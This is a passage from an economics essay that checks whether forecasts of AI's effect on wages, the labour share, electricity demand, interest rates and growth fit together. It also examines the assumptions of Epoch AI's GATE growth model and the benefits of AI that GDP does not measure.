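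The easiest projection to give up is that AI revenue comes only from added output. If firms save 27% by replacing workers with AI, as Acemoglu estimates, $2.4 trillion of AI revenue replaces $3.3 trillion of wages. Assuming workers worldwide would otherwise receive 60% of income, their share falls to 58.5% if all the displaced workers find equally well-paid jobs, and to 57.5% if none do. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect the US share to fall by 1.2 percentage points by 2030, which is close to the smaller of these falls. Neither fall fits a forecast that the labour share will stay where it is.

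### High productivity, flat pay and a stable labour share

If output per worker grows by 5% a year for five years, it rises by 28%. Flat pay would then cut the labour share from 60% to 47%. Even if a "stable" labour share can fall to 57%, average pay has to rise by 21%. This holds whatever parameters a model uses, because average pay is output per worker times the labour share.

People who appear to hold all three views often mean median pay, or pay measured against consumer prices. With a stable labour share, pay measured against consumer prices stagnates only if those prices rise about 5 percentage points a year faster than the price of output.

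The growth models with the highest forecasts don't assume a stable labour share. Cunningham reports that wages fall by about 85% in Korinek and Suh's scenario with 18% growth. Even if output stayed the same, that would reduce a labour share of 60% to about 9%. A projection that uses the 18% figure therefore can't also assume a stable labour share.

### Growth of 15% with ordinary electricity growth

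Growth near 15% a year is also predicted outside the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Wachter and Wachter quote Elon Musk's May 2026 prediction that the economy will probably double in five or six years, which means growth of 12% to 15% a year.

If US electricity use grows by 2% a year, as the IEA expects, it will be about 320 TWh higher by the start of 2030. The extreme scenario needs $66 trillion of extra capital by then. The table shows how much electricity that capital would use, depending on how much of it is in data centres. The calculation assumes Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt and a 70% load factor.

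| Data centres' share of the extra capital | Extra electricity if chip efficiency improves by 33% a year | Efficiency gain needed to stay within 320 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,800 TWh | 120% a year |
| 25% | 900 TWh | 80% a year |
| 10% | 360 TWh | 38% a year |

All three projections can hold only if data centres make up less than a tenth of the new capital and no other use of electricity grows. But the scenario relies on most of the new capital being computing equipment.

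Building the data centres abroad doesn't help much either, since the IEA expects data centres worldwide to add only about 515 TWh between 2025 and 2030.

If capital is scarcer, less electricity is needed, which makes the electricity conflict milder, but growth is also lower. With a capital supply elasticity of 1, GDP ends up 21% higher than it would be without AI, rather than 32% higher. If growth follows a path of the same shape, it reaches only about 11% in the final year and so no longer passes 15%.

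### Expected growth and today's interest rates

Suppose people expect growth of 2% for three years, then either 2% or 15% for the next seven. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of 15% growth adds to the real yield on a ten-year bond, according to the Euler equation with impatience of 2%. As before, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

| γ | 20% chance of the boom | 50% chance | Certain boom |
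|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +4.4 |
| 1 | +1.3 | +3.5 | +9.1 |
| 2 | +1.9 | +5.7 | +19.4 |

The 30-year real yield rose by 1.1 percentage points between May 2023 and May 2026. Other influences on yields could hide an effect of that size, so today's yields are compatible with a 20% chance of the boom. They are hard to reconcile with a 50% chance at any value of γ in the table.

Uncertainty can weaken this result for safe bonds. In Wachter and Wachter's model of rare booms, the safe interest rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points if investors strongly dislike risk. But each boom has only a 4% chance of arriving in any year, which is a much weaker assumption than a forecast of 15% growth.

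The simplest resolution is that few people expect such growth. Karger and colleagues' economists forecast only 3.3% by 2030 even if AI advances rapidly.

### Enormous output from ordinary spending

Some projections imply too much output for the investment behind them. Dario Amodei has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Wachter and Wachter translate this into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. Together these workers would add $52 trillion a year, more than one and a half times US GDP.

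In Wachter and Wachter's model, the output Amodei projects would make the AI sector 22 times as large as it is after the current boom. Since capital grows in proportion, AI capital would have to rise from about $1.7 trillion to $37 trillion. Goldman projects total spending of only $6.0 trillion by the end of 2030. If both projections held, returns on AI capital would be extraordinarily high, and companies would want to invest far more than Goldman projects.

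The weakest part of this set is the value of $175,000 per AI worker. The United States has about 100 million cognitive workers, and adding three times as many AI workers would greatly reduce what each worker was worth. If each AI worker were worth much less, the technology could match Amodei's description without producing $52 trillion.

### A set that fits

Goldman Sachs's forecasts for AI spending and world GDP are consistent with each other and with the IEA's electricity projection, though only just. The $6.0 trillion of spending the bank forecasts would buy about as much capacity as the IEA expects data centres to need, if they run at 40% of capacity on average. The $1.6 trillion forecast for 2030 is about 1.2% of world GDP, so a lack of saving wouldn't prevent it. That sum would buy at most 39 GW of data centres that year, less than the capacity of the gas turbines the world's factories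 make in a year.

Revenue is the tightest constraint. Goldman projected that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. If the gain builds up evenly from the start of 2027, it will be worth $3.6 trillion a year by the end of 2030. AI companies would need $2.4 trillion of that to cover their running costs and earn 10%, which would leave a third for their customers. If the gain starts in 2029, it will be worth only $1.8 trillion a year by the end of 2030, and AI companies would also need revenue from money that already goes to wages or other spending.

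The interest-rate test is easy to pass. If γ is 1, an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year would raise the ten-year real rate by about 0.7 points, which is less than long-term yields have risen since 2023.

A mistake about units could invalidate this set. The substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues adds over 2 percentage points a year to growth, compared with 1.5 in Goldman's forecast and 0.15 in Penn Wharton's. Yet Korinek and colleagues say that the scenario corresponds to Goldman's forecast and to "comparable magnitudes" from several others, including Penn Wharton. Replacing Goldman's growth forecast with Penn Wharton's would leave AI companies far short of the revenue they need.

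### The GATE model

Another way to get consistent projections is to calculate them all in one model. GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, solves for investment, automation and output together. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) present the equations in *GATE*, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, describes its three parts:

- **Compute:** investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms.
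- **Automation:** computing used for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and the rest of the computing runs "digital workers" that do them.
- **Production:** people and digital workers produce output with the help of other capital and natural resources, and part of the output pays for more AI.

A hypothetical planner chooses how much the world consumes and invests, to make a typical household as well off as possible over time. The planner's choices depend heavily on how the model combines work on different tasks:

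effective labour = (average over all tasks of workers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

"Workers" means the people and digital workers on each task. The default ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole economy. Even with unlimited digital workers on every automated task, effective labour could rise only to the following multiples of its original level.

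| Share of tasks automated | If people move to the remaining tasks | If people cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 90% | about 350 | about 35 |

If other capital keeps pace and natural resources don't run short, output can rise by about the same multiple. Automating 30% of tasks could therefore support growth of 20% a year, but only for about five years. That growth lasts longer only if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

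Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the default settings can produce growth above 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Cunningham lists the default result as growth of 30% a year by 2035.

Potlogea and Ho do not treat such results as forecasts, and they call the model's growth of 23% in 2027 "extremely unlikely". Epoch AI states in its documentation that GATE's predictions are conditional on the model's assumptions and don't represent the organisation's own views. Cunningham quotes Erdil, who doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years and thinks growth that fast would take longer to arrive.

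### Consistent results from doubtful inputs

The planner in GATE would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The five companies in Wachter and Wachter's table spent $381 billion. Half of the $25 trillion, spent on data centres at $41 billion per gigawatt, would have paid for about 300 GW in one year, more than four times what the world's gas turbine factories can supply.

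GATE includes a penalty for building too fast. With its default settings, doubling the existing stock of computing in a year costs ten times as much as it would without the penalty. The model's planner still pays because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and full automation would let AI capture much of that.

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the results less extreme by reducing the reward for research, making investors unsure how much work AI could ever do, and stopping people from moving between tasks. With all three changes, the model still gives growth of 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. The first two changes lower initial investment only to about 15% of world output.

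They conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model, and they accept that investors may see something it gets wrong. They also warn that adding obstacles until the results look sensible could mean forcing the model to give a desired answer. That is a fair worry, but keeping the original assumptions is a choice too, and several of them are doubtful:

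- Training an AI that can do every task takes 10^36.5 arithmetic operations. The estimate comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and its range runs from 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of 100 million.
- The planner is certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task.
- AI can do physical work without robots.
- Natural limits on computing allow it to use 100 times as much energy as humanity now uses for everything.

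None of these assumptions violates an accounting identity, but GATE's projected growth rate can still be badly wrong, possibly in either direction, because the model also leaves out technological progress outside AI. Epoch AI calls GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knows of, but lists calibrating it with real-world data as future work.

GATE also omits some quantities that would make its results easier to test. It has no wages, prices or interest rates, and Erdil and colleagues leave an explicit treatment of electricity supply to later versions. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub objects to the constant ρ because an AI that makes experienced staff more valuable today might later supervise or replace them. If that happened, the bottlenecks in the model would change during the years it simulates.

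### Benefits that GDP leaves out

GDP mostly leaves out what people get for free. If a free chatbot helps a family with its tax return, GDP doesn't include the help, and the family may stop paying an accountant. Economists call the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it consumer surplus. In Cunningham's column for consumer surplus, thirteen of the fourteen entries are "not discussed". Korinek and colleagues also leave out the value of AI that people use at home. Projections that conflict on GDP might therefore be compatible on welfare.

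This objection resolves some of the conflicts, but not the one in the set with high AI spending, because free services don't pay for data centres. The more of AI's value customers receive for free, the harder it is for investors to earn 10%.

Free services can improve workers' lives while their pay stagnates, but they don't remove the contradiction between high productivity, flat pay and a stable labour share. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and pay is $60,000, and AI then provides free services worth $20,000 per worker. Adding the services only to output makes the labour share appear to fall from 60% to 50%. Adding them to workers' income as well raises the share to 67%. The share stays at 60% only if workers receive $12,000 of the services, and then their income, including those services, has risen by 20%.

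The objection is strongest for interest rates. Free AI might make people much better off while they still value an extra dollar as much as before. They would then have no reason to save less, so rapid gains in welfare could coexist with low interest rates. The objection is weaker for electricity, because free services use power too. Welfare could grow by 15% a year under the IEA's electricity projection only if AI's benefit per unit of energy rose substantially from year to year.

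Leisure is another benefit that GDP omits. If AI doubled output per hour and everyone worked half as long, GDP would stay the same. Productivity can therefore grow very quickly while GDP grows slowly. However, Citadel Securities points out that in 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour week, but people chose to consume more instead.

Unmeasured benefits would have to be very large to close the widest gaps between forecasts. Goldman's productivity estimate implies a gain in total factor productivity of about 10% over ten years, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66%. In a $33 trillion economy, the difference is about $3.1 trillion a year, or over $11,000 for each American adult. The gap between Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's estimates is about $1,000 per adult a year, and free services could plausibly be worth that much.

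GDP can also overstate the benefits of AI. Cunningham notes that Acemoglu considers AI tasks with "negative social value". If criminals use AI to write convincing scams and banks pay for AI to block them, the banks' customers may be no safer than before, even though the AI companies earned revenue from both the criminals and the banks.
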